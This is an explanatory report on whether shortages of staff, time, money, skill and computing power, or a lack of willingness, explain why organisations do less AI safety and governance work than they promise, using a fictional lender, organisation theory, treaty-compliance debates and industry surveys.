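# Resource limits and willingness as barriers to AI safety work in organisations

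## What it means to lack resources and what it means to lack willingness

Safety work is any work meant to find, prevent or reduce harm from an AI system, from testing and documentation to research and security. Many organisations that build or use AI promise such work and then do little of it. This difference between what an organisation says it will do about AI risk and what it does is called the intention-practice gap. One common explanation is a resource constraint, meaning a shortage of people, working time, money, skill or computing power that limits what the organisation can do. Another is a lack of willingness, meaning the organisation will not give up much of its other goals for safety. The remedies differ, since extra staff help much more when a company wants to do the work but lacks the people than when it puts other goals first.

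A hypothetical lender with two thousand employees has an AI policy that requires a risk review before any system goes into use. The policy's named owner is a manager who came from the privacy office and still spends half the week on privacy. The lender runs sixty AI systems, including a customer chatbot and a model that scores loan applications, and forty of them have never been reviewed. The manager says nobody is free to do the reviews.

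This fictional lender's situation is ordinary. Australia's financial regulator, ASIC (2024), collected data on 624 uses of AI at 23 financial firms as of December 2023. About half the firms had adapted their risk policies to AI, and ASIC could not always tell whether they applied those policies consistently. More than half of the uses were under two years old or still in development. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026), a poll of American technology executives, reported that 52% of department-level AI projects were running without formal approval or oversight. EY sells advice on AI oversight, so the figure should be treated with some caution.

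### What the work is and who does it

In a company that uses AI, most safety work is part of AI governance, which means the roles, rules and reviews by which an organisation decides how it builds and uses AI. Someone has to keep a list of the systems, classify them by risk, assess the risky ones, check the vendors and deal with incidents. Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026) describes a survey by the software vendor OneTrust in which risk classification and impact assessment were the most common of these activities.

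The staff come from several professions. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025), a study by the privacy association IAPP and the software firm Credo AI, describes a small core team of lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists at the payments company Mastercard. The team screens the company's AI projects, concentrates on the riskier ones and calls in specialists such as intellectual property lawyers when needed. A review of the fictional lender's loan model would need a similar mix: a data scientist to test whether the model treats groups of applicants differently, a lawyer to check the result against lending law, a loan officer to explain how staff use the score, and a manager with enough authority to hold the launch.

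Companies that build AI products have the same duties and some further ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners doing responsible AI, the name companies use for work on the fairness, transparency, privacy and safety of their systems. The three tasks researchers have studied most are fairness testing, making a model's outputs explainable, and documentation. Engineers and data scientists do much of the testing, while designers, user researchers and programme managers help explain models to the people who depend on them.

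Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable models and also do safety work on the models themselves. Their staff test for dangerous abilities (such as helping with cyberattacks), study how to make the models behave as intended, and guard them against theft. This takes machine-learning researchers, security engineers and experts in the dangerous subjects being tested. Many of the researchers could instead be building the next product.

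### Five resources that do not trade freely

Headcount is the number of staff positions an organisation gives to a task. Time is the working hours staff can spend on the task and the days the project schedule leaves for it. Money pays for salaries, tools and outside auditors. Skill is the ability to do the task properly. Computing power is the chips available to run tests and experiments.

Headcount and available time differ in the lender's case, where the one named owner provides only half a person's time. The same gap may be growing at other organisations. In Fuelle and Sentinella's survey, 57% of respondents expected the privacy function to take on more AI governance. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit and security professionals, found a median privacy team of five people among its respondents, down from eight a year earlier. The two surveys had different respondents, so together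 they suggest growing pressure on staff time but do not measure it. Adding people also cannot always make up for a short schedule. If the product team freezes a model three days before launch and testing it requires two weeks of data, a second tester does not help.

An organisation can hire skilled staff only if it can pay what they ask. Interviewees in *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) could not match private-sector salaries, and one reported struggling to attract qualified AI engineers. Heavy workloads left little time to train existing staff, so non-specialists often evaluated the tools. Cheap or free software does not make up for missing skills either. In one study that Deng and colleagues reviewed, many practitioners ran every fairness metric in a toolkit without knowing which ones suited their model, then used the metrics they picked to defend it.

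The lender could run its tests on an ordinary server, so computing power hardly matters to it. At a frontier developer, computing power can determine what research gets done. Safety researchers who lack chips can study only small models. If the developer has chips but no safety researchers, it uses the chips for training and for serving products.

### The binding constraint

Since one resource cannot simply stand in for another, the total matters less than the scarcest item. A binding constraint is the limit whose loosening would increase the work done, while loosening the others would not. The idea owes much to development economics, where Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, asked why long lists of reforms had so often failed to make poor countries grow. They wrote the effect of changing one distortion in an economy, such as a tax or a market failure, as

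du/dτⱼ = −λⱼ + Σᵢ λᵢ ∂(μᵢˢ − μᵢᵖ)/∂τⱼ

Here u is welfare, τⱼ is the size of distortion j, and λⱼ is the direct gain from easing that distortion a little. The sum adds up the side effects on every other distorted activity i, each weighted by the gap between the activity's value to society (μˢ) and its value to private actors (μᵖ). Because these side effects are nearly impossible to work out in advance, the three economists advise reformers to target the distortion with the largest λ.

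The lender's arithmetic is simpler. Suppose one review takes 20 hours of a compliance officer, 10 hours of a data scientist, and one week in which the product team leaves the system unchanged. The lender has 80 compliance hours and 10 data-science hours a month, and its product managers allow two such weeks. The number of reviews per month is then

min(80/20, 10/10, 2) = 1

and the backlog of forty will take forty months. A second compliance officer changes nothing. A second block of 10 data-science hours doubles the output to two reviews. A third block adds nothing, because the product managers' two weeks have become the limit, and that limit is a decision about how much disruption to accept.

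In real organisations, several limits may each hold the work back a little, as in the economists' equation, where every distortion can have its own λ. Loosening one limit can do harm. In one of the economists' examples, a government cuts the tariff on an imported component but keeps the tariff on the finished product, which makes an already overprotected industry more profitable. A safety counterpart might be a tool that lets untrained staff approve systems quickly. The lender's backlog would shrink, but its forty approvals would give little assurance that the systems were safe.

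### Three levels of willingness

Willingness is how much of its other goals an organisation will give up for safety. Its statements and its choices are both evidence of willingness, but statements, such as written policies, are easier to produce. Some companies keep a policy for outsiders to see while daily work goes on without it, a practice that organisation scholars call decoupling.

An organisation's willingness is easier to judge from what it ranks first. About 47% of Fuelle and Sentinella's respondents said AI governance was among their organisation's top five strategic priorities, while 85% of the technology leaders in EY's poll put speed to market ahead of exhaustive AI vetting. Both can be true of the same company, since speed can rank above governance within the top five. The word "exhaustive" also raises the second figure, because a sensible manager might refuse exhaustive vetting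 and still pay for adequate vetting.

The most telling evidence of willingness is what an organisation gives up for safety, such as by delaying a launch, dropping a feature, or hiring a safety tester instead of a product engineer. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports an EY finding that 47% of AI decision-makers know their organisation has bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. Limited resources don't easily explain this, because a process existed and people went around it, though a process with too few reviewers encourages this. However, OneTrust's respondents named autonomous AI workflows as the projects that governance requirements most often slowed, paused or complicated, so at least some companies do accept delays.

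Deng and colleagues distinguish awareness, knowledge and attitude, which people tend to confuse. Awareness is recognising that responsible AI issues exist and matter to the organisation. Knowledge is having the skills and training to deal with them. Attitude is how much practitioners and organisations value responsible AI principles relative to competing goals such as speed to market or model accuracy. In these terms, knowledge is a resource and attitude is willingness, while awareness comes before both.

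The firms ASIC questioned show why it is useful to separate a lack of resources from a lack of willingness. Very few raised the risk of algorithmic bias unprompted, though more could show that they had considered it once asked. Some knew that bias in their data could affect outcomes but did not appear to keep testing for it. They may not have known how to test, or they may not have thought it worth the trouble, and the evidence fits both explanations equally well. The distinction also applies to individuals. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) is about practitioners who encounter responsible AI issues in their everyday jobs but are not motivated to lead on them, and training alone may not change that.

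### The team's view and the company's view

A harder problem is that the same fact can be both a shortage and a choice. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, leaders often directed hiring towards products and models and away from responsible AI, and safety teams had to work within timelines and budgets that product teams had set. These limits are real for a safety team, which cannot gain staff by working harder, but they result from the company's decisions. If the lender hired thirty software engineers last year, its manager is right that nobody is free to do the reviews, but the lender chose to hire engineers instead of reviewers.

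Some shortages are constraints rather than choices. A start-up with six months of cash may have no money to reallocate, and a hospital may advertise for a year without finding anyone who understands both medicine and machine learning. A shortage is a constraint if the company could not have obtained the resource in time at a price it could survive paying, and a choice if the company had the resource and used it elsewhere. In many cases between these two, the company could have paid but at a real cost, and it is useful to ask how large that cost was.

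Among Fuelle and Sentinella's respondents, 64% called their AI governance budget insufficient, and only 10% cited a lack of board support. This could mean that boards are willing but lack resources, or that they express support without having to give anything up. A question about board support can't settle which is true because it doesn't ask what boards would give up for AI governance, and surveys seldom ask this.

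### A strong claim and a weak one

The strong form of the claim is that a lack of resources is the main barrier to safety work in most organisations, and that with more resources they would do considerably more of it even if their leaders' priorities stayed the same. The weak form is that a lack of resources is one of several barriers, and that some organisations would do more safety work if they had more staff, time or money.

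The two forms need different evidence. The best support for the strong form would be cases where an organisation gained staff or time for some outside reason and its safety work increased roughly in proportion. Harvard's Growth Lab, which uses growth diagnostics in its field projects, adds a market test. A binding constraint is usually scarce and therefore expensive, and the next question is why nobody has removed it. Companies that truly lack reviewers should be advertising for them and bidding up their pay. Evidence against the strong form would include rich companies skipping the same steps as poor ones, leaders moving new safety staff to product work at the next deadline, or safety teams shrinking while the rest of the company grew.

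Fuelle and Sentinella's survey provides initial evidence on the market test. Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional AI governance staff over the next twelve months, yet just 8% said their organisation was recruiting AI governance professionals. That looks like weak bidding for scarce staff. But many organisations move people into this work from privacy or legal teams, which would not show up as recruitment, and the answers date from spring 2024.

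The weak form is much easier to support, because one credible case in which added staff led to added work is enough. Refuting it would mean showing that extra resources almost never make a difference. It is also less informative, since nearly any unfinished task would have gone faster with more people. Economists have had the same problem. In *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth*, Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues count the difficulty of disproving a finance constraint among the thorniest findings of more than a decade of practice. The opposite claim can become just as hard to refute if its defenders treat every undone review as proof that the company did not care.

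A fair test of whether resources or willingness is the barrier must be able to count against either explanation. Suppose the fictional lender gets a full-time data scientist for six months and nothing else changes. If leaders keep the newcomer on reviews, output rises from one review a month to two, and the backlog falls by twelve instead of six. This gain supports the weak form, but reviews of the remaining twenty-eight systems will go no faster until the product managers allow more than two weeks a month.

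## Theories of why a willing organisation may still not act

Suppose the fictional lender's leaders sincerely want all sixty AI systems reviewed and have signed a policy to that effect, yet forty still have no review. Scholars of organisations have several explanations of how this can happen without anyone deciding against safety. These explanations differ on what would happen if the lender simply hired more people, which makes them useful for interpreting evidence.

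### Slack and the review queue

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a company as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders and others whose goals conflict. Each group stays as long as it gets enough from the coalition. Organisational slack is whatever the company has beyond the payments needed to hold the coalition together. Suzuki, writing on slack and innovation, thinks this may be the most straightforward and neutral definition. Slack can be wages or dividends that are higher than necessary, prices that are lower than necessary, or staff with spare hours.

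Cyert and March thought a coalition such as a company lives with conflicting goals partly by attending to them at different times. A lender might chase growth in spring and careful reviews in autumn without anyone noticing that the spring launches caused the autumn backlog. Spare people and money make these conflicts easier to live with. They also allow projects that one department cares about but managers would turn down in a lean year, such as reviewing a loan model that seems to work. If this account is right, safety work should grow in good years and shrink in bad ones even when nobody's opinion of it changes.

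Research on whether slack is good for companies has given mixed results. *The Importance of Slack for New Organizations Facing ‘Tough’ Environments* (Bradley et al., 2010) describes one view that slack causes inefficiency and another that it supports cooperation and experimentation and protects companies from shocks. Researchers have partly reconciled the findings by fitting curves instead of straight lines, so that the effect of more slack depends on how much a company already has. These studies measure business performance, not safety, so they only loosely support Cyert and March's account here.

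A company can also have slack in one place and a shortage in another. *Capital Rationing and Organizational Slack in Capital Budgeting* links both to unequal information. The members of a firm know different things and have their own objectives, so some activities get more than they need while others get too little, even where extra money would more than pay for itself. The lender's head office, for example, can't check how long a loan-model review takes, so it suspects padding and grants the compliance manager half the staff the manager asked for. The manager then has too few staff, although the company has money and nobody in head office is against reviews.

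Slack has a visible cost, because someone is idle. Its benefit is harder to see and takes a little queueing theory to explain. Suppose new reviews arrive at random at an average rate of a per week, and the review team can clear c per week. The mean time from a review's arrival to its completion, in weeks, is then

1/(c − a)

This formula assumes that one team takes reviews one at a time in order of arrival, that reviews arrive independently, that their lengths vary widely (following an exponential distribution), that a is less than c, and that the queue has had enough time to settle into a steady pattern.

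If the team can clear 10 reviews a week and 8 arrive, the average review is finished half a week after it arrives. At 9.5 arrivals a week, it takes two weeks, so a 19% rise in arrivals quadruples the delay. If the lender has promised its product teams an answer within a week, then on the same assumptions about 14% of reviews would miss that deadline at 8 arrivals a week and 61% would miss it at 9.5. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took the team the same time to do, the two-week average would fall to just over one week, but delays would still rise steeply near full capacity.

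A review team that can finish 10 reviews a week is idle a fifth of the time when 8 arrive, and a cost-conscious director may well decide that it can take on more work. When 9.5 arrive, the team looks efficient, but product teams are looking for ways to avoid it. Complaints about staffing are most credible at this point, since raising capacity to 11 reviews a week would cut the average turnaround from two weeks to less than five days. A director can still refuse the extra staff in good faith, because the team eventually finishes every review.

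### What reaches the agenda

Spare reviewers don't help much if the people who decide on launches never think about reviews. Ocasio (1997) argued in *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* that a firm's behaviour depends on how it distributes its decision-makers' attention, which includes what they notice, how they interpret it, and where they put their time and effort. Managers act on the few issues they focus on, and those issues depend on the situation they are in. The firm's rules, resources and relationships determine who ends up in which situation.

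Ocasio supported the point about situations with field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less where they saw a single piece of litter, or litter in a line along the curb as if someone had swept it. These sights drew their attention to the norm against littering, while their values presumably stayed the same. Littering is very different from work on loan models, and Ocasio offered the wider account as a set of concepts and mechanisms, not as a finished theory.

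In a company, the situations are mostly meetings, reports and budget rounds. Ocasio's example is a committee meeting, where the place, length and agenda affect what people think about, so that holding the meeting in a factory makes production problems more prominent. If the lender's risk committee meets four times a year and its product committee meets every week, its leaders will think about launches far more often than about reviews. More reviewers would not change that, but five minutes on reviews at the weekly product meeting might, and would need almost no extra resources. The financial firms that ASIC questioned fit this pattern fairly well, since few of them raised algorithmic bias until ASIC asked.

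Inattention is hard to distinguish from unwillingness, though. Ocasio argued that a firm's attention is steered partly by its unwritten rules about how to succeed, which rank issues by importance. If launches fill the agenda because they earn promotions, the company neglects reviews because of its priorities. *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph et al., 2024) restates Ocasio's definition of strategy as the pattern of a firm's attention. By that definition, safety isn't a strategic priority at a company that never gets round to it. Leaders who have never heard of the backlog can fairly blame limited attention, but that excuse is much weaker once the compliance manager has raised the backlog at three budget rounds.

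### Drift towards the boundary

Besides neglecting work they never took up, as Ocasio describes, people also lose safeguards they already have. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), Jens Rasmussen, who worked on industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, explained how this happens. He pictured daily work as movement inside a space bounded by economic failure, unacceptable workload and unsafe work. People have some freedom inside this space and constantly try small variations. Management's demands for efficiency push them away from economic failure, and their own search for easier methods takes them away from overwork. Both movements tend to bring them closer to unsafe work.

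Hazardous systems usually have several layers of protection, so dropping one has no immediate visible effect, and people elsewhere go on relying on it. Rasmussen mapped the decisions that led to a ferry capsizing at Zeebrugge in 1987. The factors included extra equipment that a shipyard had added, overloaded trucks, too many passengers, time pressure from operations managers and the ship's transfer to a different port. People in separate departments made the decisions at different times, and none of them could see how they combined. At the lender, a data scientist might shorten the fairness test because compliance will look at the result, while the compliance officer signs quickly because the data scientist has already tested the model.

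Rasmussen expected people to adapt to a wider safety margin until they had used it up. If the lender doubled its reviewers, its product managers might start handing in less careful work. A safety campaign counteracts this only while it lasts. He preferred to make the edge of safe operation visible and let people learn to work near it. The lender could do this by barring the launch of any loan model whose approval rates for equally creditworthy groups differ by more than two percentage points. A frontier AI developer would find it harder, because nobody may know where the edge is for a model with unfamiliar abilities.

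His evidence included court reports on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl. Companies that cut costs for years without an accident don't generate court reports, so these cases can't show how often drift ends in disaster. Experiments that deliberately vary time pressure are a better guide to how people respond to it. The theory also leaves willingness partly open. Nobody at the company that ran the Zeebrugge ferry chose to capsize it, but management created the pressure for efficiency and could have eased it.

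### The capability trap

Companies often try to relieve such pressure by improving the way they work, but most of these attempts achieve little. Repenning and Sterman (2001) studied why in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*. They used more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to oil, to build a model in which a team's output depends on the hours it works and the capability of its process. Capability grows when people spend time on improvement, such as training, maintenance and documentation, and decays without upkeep.

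A team that has fallen behind can work longer or improve its process. Lengthening the working week by a fifth might raise output by a fifth, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a better process makes every later hour more productive. Improvement takes months or years to produce results, however, and sometimes fails, so people under pressure work longer instead. When they can't work any longer, they spend less time on improvement. Output rises at first because capability takes time to decay, but as it decays the team falls further behind and has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The lender would be in it if each review took twenty hours for lack of a standard template and the compliance officer never had a free week to write one.

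When pressure seems to work, managers in the trap tend to conclude wrongly that staff had not been trying. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, and its manager turns up the pressure. Staff find two hours by cutting breaks and web-surfing and the other four by skipping training and process improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours and overestimates the effect of the pressure by as much as a factor of three. Staff often hide their shortcuts, which makes the mistake harder to correct, and engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

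Another company spent millions on a new process for developing products, with little effect in most cases. Its managers blamed the engineers' lack of discipline, while the engineers said that they had never had time to take the courses and that the new process came on top of their normal work. Repenning and Sterman mostly sided with the engineers, who saw the problem as one of resources rather than willingness, but didn't think the managers were ill-intentioned. Their *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, a close study of one firm's attempts to improve two of its main processes, again stressed how managers' explanations of poor performance interact with the delay before improvement brings results.

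The chemicals company Du Pont is an example of how an apparent shortage of staff can be misleading. In 1991 it found that it had more maintenance employees per dollar of plant value than any company it compared itself with, yet its mechanics worked more overtime and its plants ran 10–15% less of the time than the industry leaders' plants. After years of cost-cutting, mechanics were repairing breakdowns that planned maintenance would have prevented. A company team built a simulation game in which employees ran a plant and saw that planned maintenance makes results worse before it makes them better. At plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants without it they rose by 7%.

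A BP oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, adopted the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose 30% in the first six months and improved greatly later. One team took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known about the problem and how to solve it for eight years. Repenning and Sterman thought the only barrier had been the belief that there was no time or money for improvement. Plants were not assigned to the programme at random in either case, so keener managers may explain some of the gains. Still, the butane case is a reason not to take reports of a resource constraint at face value, since people who sincerely believed they had no time turned out to have enough.

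The trap also complicates the test of giving the lender a data scientist for six months. If the pressure stayed the same, the newcomer would probably end up clearing urgent reviews. If the newcomer worked on better tools instead, output might fall during the trial and recover only afterwards, and leaders would conclude that extra staff don't help. *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to child abuse, American health care and the collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis. This wide reach is a reason for caution, because almost any failing organisation has busy people and neglected upkeep. A more specific test would be to protect some hours for improvement without adding staff, and check whether output rose after a delay.

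### Policies that outsiders can see

Sometimes an organisation cares more about appearing to do the work than about doing it. John Meyer and Brian Rowan, in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), argued that organisations adopt many of their offices, titles and procedures because society regards them as proper. These bring legitimacy, and with it funding and customers, whether or not they improve the work. The procedures often get in the way of the practical work, or conflict with each other because different outsiders expect different things.

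Decoupling is a way out of this. A decoupled organisation relies on everyone's good faith and avoids close inspection, which would expose the gap between its procedures and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan noted that hospitals can report how many patients they treated instead of how many they cured. An AI policy can serve the lender similarly, because its regulator, investors and business customers all like to see one, and few will ask how many reviews the lender finished.

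Meyer and Rowan did not think such organisations were simply lying, and staff may believe in the policy while they work around it. Hiring more people would do little for safety in a decoupled organisation, because the new staff would write more policies and fill in more forms. Outsiders who check the work itself should make a difference. One sign of decoupling is that an organisation does not collect the data that would show its policy failing. A company that is merely short of staff usually knows how long its backlog is, while a company that decouples has reasons not to measure it.

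### The same argument about treaties

Scholars of international relations have debated whether governments break treaties because they are unable or unwilling to comply. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally mean to keep the treaties they sign. When they fail, the usual reasons are vague treaty language, a lack of capacity, and the time it takes to change an economy. A government that signs a pollution treaty, for example, has to change what thousands of private firms do, which takes laws, inspectors, laboratories and money. Chayes and Chayes therefore expected clearer rules, openness about performance and technical help to do more good than sanctions.

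George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that most states comply with most treaties and that punishment is rare, but argued that states choose which treaties to sign, and that many of those treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway. They called a treaty deeper the further it moves states from what they would have done without it. A state gains more by cheating on a deep treaty while the others comply, so a deep treaty needs a stronger threat of punishment. On this view, good behaviour under shallow treaties is no evidence that help and openness would be enough for deep ones.

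Companies' AI policies have the same problem. If the lender's policy asked only for a one-page form, an outsider would learn almost nothing about its willingness from full compliance. The work that remains undone is more informative. If the forty unreviewed systems are mostly those that need rare skills to test, Chayes and Chayes have the better explanation. If they are the ones whose delay would cost the most revenue, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have the better one. The two explanations may be hard to distinguish, since a lender's most profitable model can also be its hardest to test. One useful difference between companies and states is that a regulator can often inspect and fine a company.

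### Why the share of staff is a poor guide

An outsider usually sees only how many people a company has put on safety. A small calculation shows how little that reveals. It is an illustration and describes no real company. Let H be a company's total staff, P the minimum it needs to keep the business alive, s the number of people on safety, and w the weight its leaders put on safety. Everyone left over, H − P − s, works on growth. The leaders choose s to maximise

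ln(H − P − s) + w ln(s)

The logarithms mean that each extra person on either task adds less than the one before. At the best choice, moving one more person from growth to safety would gain nothing, so w/s = 1/(H − P − s). Rearranging gives

s = (w/(1 + w)) (H − P)

A hypothetical start-up has 100 staff, needs 80 of them to survive, and has leaders who value safety as much as growth (w = 1). It puts half of its 20 free people on safety, or 10% of its staff. A large company has 1,000 staff, also needs 80 to survive, and has leaders who give safety a weight of about 0.122. It puts 100 of its 920 free people on safety, which is also 10% of its staff. Judged by these shares alone, the two companies would seem equally committed to safety, and the same problem applies to staffing figures from frontier AI developers.

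If each company got 100 more staff, the start-up would add 50 people to safety and the large company about 11. If both instead doubled the weight they put on safety, the start-up would add about 3 people and the large company about 80. These responses, unlike the shares, show that the start-up is limited mainly by staff and the large company mainly by willingness.

The result depends on P staying the same. If the start-up's business also grew and needed 80 of the 100 new people to keep going, the start-up would have only 20 more free people and would add 10 to safety, almost exactly what the large company adds. A growing company that cares a lot about safety can therefore look unwilling, so anyone using this test needs to know what the new people were hired to do. The calculation also assumes that staff are interchangeable, which the lender's experience with data scientists contradicts.

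### The safety budget

For frontier AI developers, the most direct treatment of the same question is *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a post by Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety research group Redwood Research. In this tradeoff model, a developer can make its AI safer only by giving up some usefulness, and it is willing or able to give up only so much. That limit is its safety budget, which covers losses in speed, money or product quality. Someone who wants more safety can look for methods that achieve more within the same budget, or can try to increase the budget. At the extreme, a larger budget could mean not releasing a model at all.

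Shlegeris gives two reasons why a budget might be limited. A "rushed reasonable developer" has the same beliefs and values as the person who wants safety, but circumstances force it to keep building. It might think it would be disastrous if a competitor a year behind caught up. Under "limited political will", the developer cares much less about the risk, and safety-minded people can only win concessions from it. Both developers might spend the same amount on safety, as the start-up and the large company did.

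A rushed reasonable developer already makes the tradeoff that a safety-minded person would make in its place, so easing its constraint would increase its safety budget, but urging it to care more would not. Shlegeris points out that if extra progress is worth less and less to such a developer, anything that makes it more powerful, even research that improves its products, should lead it to spend more on safety. He adds that the effect is weaker in practice because advances spread to rival companies. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* supports the point about rivals with a mathematical model of competing developers, in which safety tends to be higher when one developer has an overwhelming advantage and lower when competitors are evenly matched.

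Whether competition counts as a constraint is debatable. A developer that says it is rushed has usually decided to keep competing, and someone who doubts its reasons for doing so will regard the rush as a choice, even if the developer considers it necessary. As with the lender's shortages, the question is whether the developer could have slowed down and survived the consequences.

Persuasion and bargaining can both work when political will is limited. If the developer has the same values but thinks the risk is smaller, good evidence may change its mind, and it may even be grateful. Otherwise, valuable employees can threaten to quit. Redwood Research's post describes the cleanest bargain as one in which the developer accepts changes up to a fixed total cost and the safety-minded staff choose which changes. They will pick those that reduce risk most for the money. The limit then works much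 like an ordinary budget, and raising it makes the developer safer.

Shlegeris thinks this no longer holds when the pressure comes from people with other beliefs or priorities, which he considers plausibly the more important case. A developer criticised by employees who have not thought hard about the issue will choose the cheapest way to calm them. One that answers to outside risk assessors will focus on what the assessors can justify to their own audience. Lawmakers must choose safety measures in advance, favour those that an outsider can verify, and contend with company lobbying. A law that capped total risk would avoid much of this, but he doubts that governments will pass one, because he expects companies to run risks so high that regulators who believed the risks were real would take far more drastic action.

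In these cases Shlegeris advises judging a safety measure by its political feasibility, which depends on its cost to the developer, how easily outsiders can understand and verify it, and which groups happen to like it. This resembles the situation Meyer and Rowan describe, since the developer is trying to satisfy its audience. Such pressure also makes giving a company more staff a weaker test of its willingness. A developer under that pressure might put fifty new people on safety and assign all of them to work that regulators can check, so counting the new staff would overstate both its willingness and the safety it gained.

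## Surveys that ask organisations what holds them back

Since headcount is such weak evidence of motives, consultants, software vendors and professional associations have asked organisations what holds them back. Their surveys usually offer a list of barriers and let each respondent tick several. In most results, shortages of skill, staff or money rank near the top and a lack of support from leaders ranks near the bottom. At face value this supports the strong claim that resources are the main barrier, but the answers depend a good deal on who fills in the survey and which barriers it lists.

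### The survey behind the AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly collection of statistics about AI. The barrier figures in its *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) come from a survey HAI ran with the consulting firm McKinsey. About 500 organisations took part between December 2025 and January 2026, according to McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026). Respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk management or AI investment, or had expertise in these areas. HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) covers the previous round, which had 759 respondents in more than 30 countries. Respondents in both rounds were asked for the main obstacles to implementing responsible AI measures.

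| Obstacle | 2024 round | 2025–26 round |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and training gaps | 51% | 59% |
| Resource or budget constraints | 45% | 48% |
| Regulatory uncertainty | 40% | 41% |
| Technical limitations | 32% | 38% |
| Organisational resistance | 22% | 26% |
| Lack of executive support | 16% | 14% |
| Other | 2% | 0% |

Both rounds listed the same obstacles but surveyed different people. If both samples had been random, a change would need to exceed roughly four to six points, depending on the answer, to be unlikely to result from chance. Only knowledge gaps and technical limitations rose by more than that. Respondents also ticked slightly more boxes in the second round, about 2.3 each instead of 2.1, which raises the percentages for most answers. Resource constraints received a little over a fifth of all ticks in both rounds. So there is no good evidence that resources have become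 a bigger barrier. There is also little evidence for McKinsey's statement that executive support has improved, since the change was only two points.

The 2024 round shows that the barriers a summary emphasises can depend on who writes it. McKinsey's *Insights on responsible AI from the Global AI Trust Maturity Survey* named knowledge gaps and regulatory uncertainty as significant challenges but not resource constraints, although these ranked second. It concluded that organisations lacked clarity about the right practices, a problem that the advice McKinsey sells is better suited to than a lack of money.

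The newer round also asked about obstacles to the full-scale use of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Security and risk concerns were the most common answer, at 62%. Resource constraints came fifth at 34%, and lack of executive support came last of the named obstacles at 9%. Respondents could also choose unclear or insufficient business value, and 32% did. The question was about using more AI, not making it safer, so these figures can't be applied to responsible AI. The list of obstacles to responsible AI did not include business value, so it is unknown how many respondents would have chosen it there.

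Stanford HAI also wrote that AI-specific governance roles grew 17% in 2025, but its chart shows that the share of organisations giving such roles primary responsibility for AI governance rose from 14% to 17%. The chart doesn't count jobs, and a three-point rise could be due to chance. Two other changes were clearer. The share of organisations with no main owner for AI governance fell from 9% to 5%, and the share without any responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11%. Organisations seem to be formalising the work, though a policy and a named owner are among the parts that need the fewest resources, as the fictional lender's half-time manager illustrates.

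### The IAPP's longer list

In spring 2024, the IAPP surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries for the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*. Its question about challenges in delivering AI governance offered a much longer list of 22 possible answers, and respondents ticked between five and six on average.

The two most common answers, at 49% each, were a lack of understanding of AI and a lack of understanding of the organisation's governance obligations. Next were unclear expectations about AI (39%), too few AI resources for the governance work required (37%), no senior representation for AI governance (35%), budget constraints (32%), a shortage of qualified professionals (31%) and competing priorities (31%). Missing or ineffective governance technology followed at 28%, then poor integration with other risk management and difficulty keeping up with the AI market at 27% each. The other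 answers, on matters such as internal communication, changing laws and isolated governance teams, ranged from 26% to 10%. Lack of board support was the least common named answer.

Fuelle and Sentinella concluded that most organisations have the support of upper management and the board but lack qualified staff and struggle with budgets. Their own results cast doubt on this. AI governance had no seat at senior meetings according to 35% of respondents, which can happen even when the board approves of it. Competing priorities were cited by 31%, about the same share as budget constraints. In a separate question about reporting on AI governance, 44% said it had no clear mandate in their organisation. None of these responses is a refusal to do the work, but they suggest that some organisations give it low priority.

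The budget answers are odd too. Although 64% of respondents called their AI governance budget insufficient, only 32% listed budget constraints as a challenge. Of those who listed them, 83% also called the budget insufficient, which is about 27% of all respondents. If the same people answered both questions, roughly 37% thought the budget was too small but did not list it as a challenge, so they reported a shortage but not a binding constraint.

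Respondents with larger AI governance budgets seem less likely to call them insufficient, but the decline is slow. The share was 64% for budgets under $100,000, 70% for budgets between $100,000 and $1 million, and 55% for budgets between $1 million and $5 million. It fell to 31% above $5 million, but the percentages for that group fit a sample of only 13 people. The share of organisations recruiting also rose with budget, from 6% in the lowest group to 13%, 18% and 38%. A resource constraint would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in willingness, if the organisations that care most set the largest budgets and hire the most people.

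The same survey gives reason for caution about forecasts of growth in AI governance jobs. Respondents expected their organisations to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year, but most existing teams were small, and Fuelle and Sentinella saw no indication that they would grow significantly in 2025.

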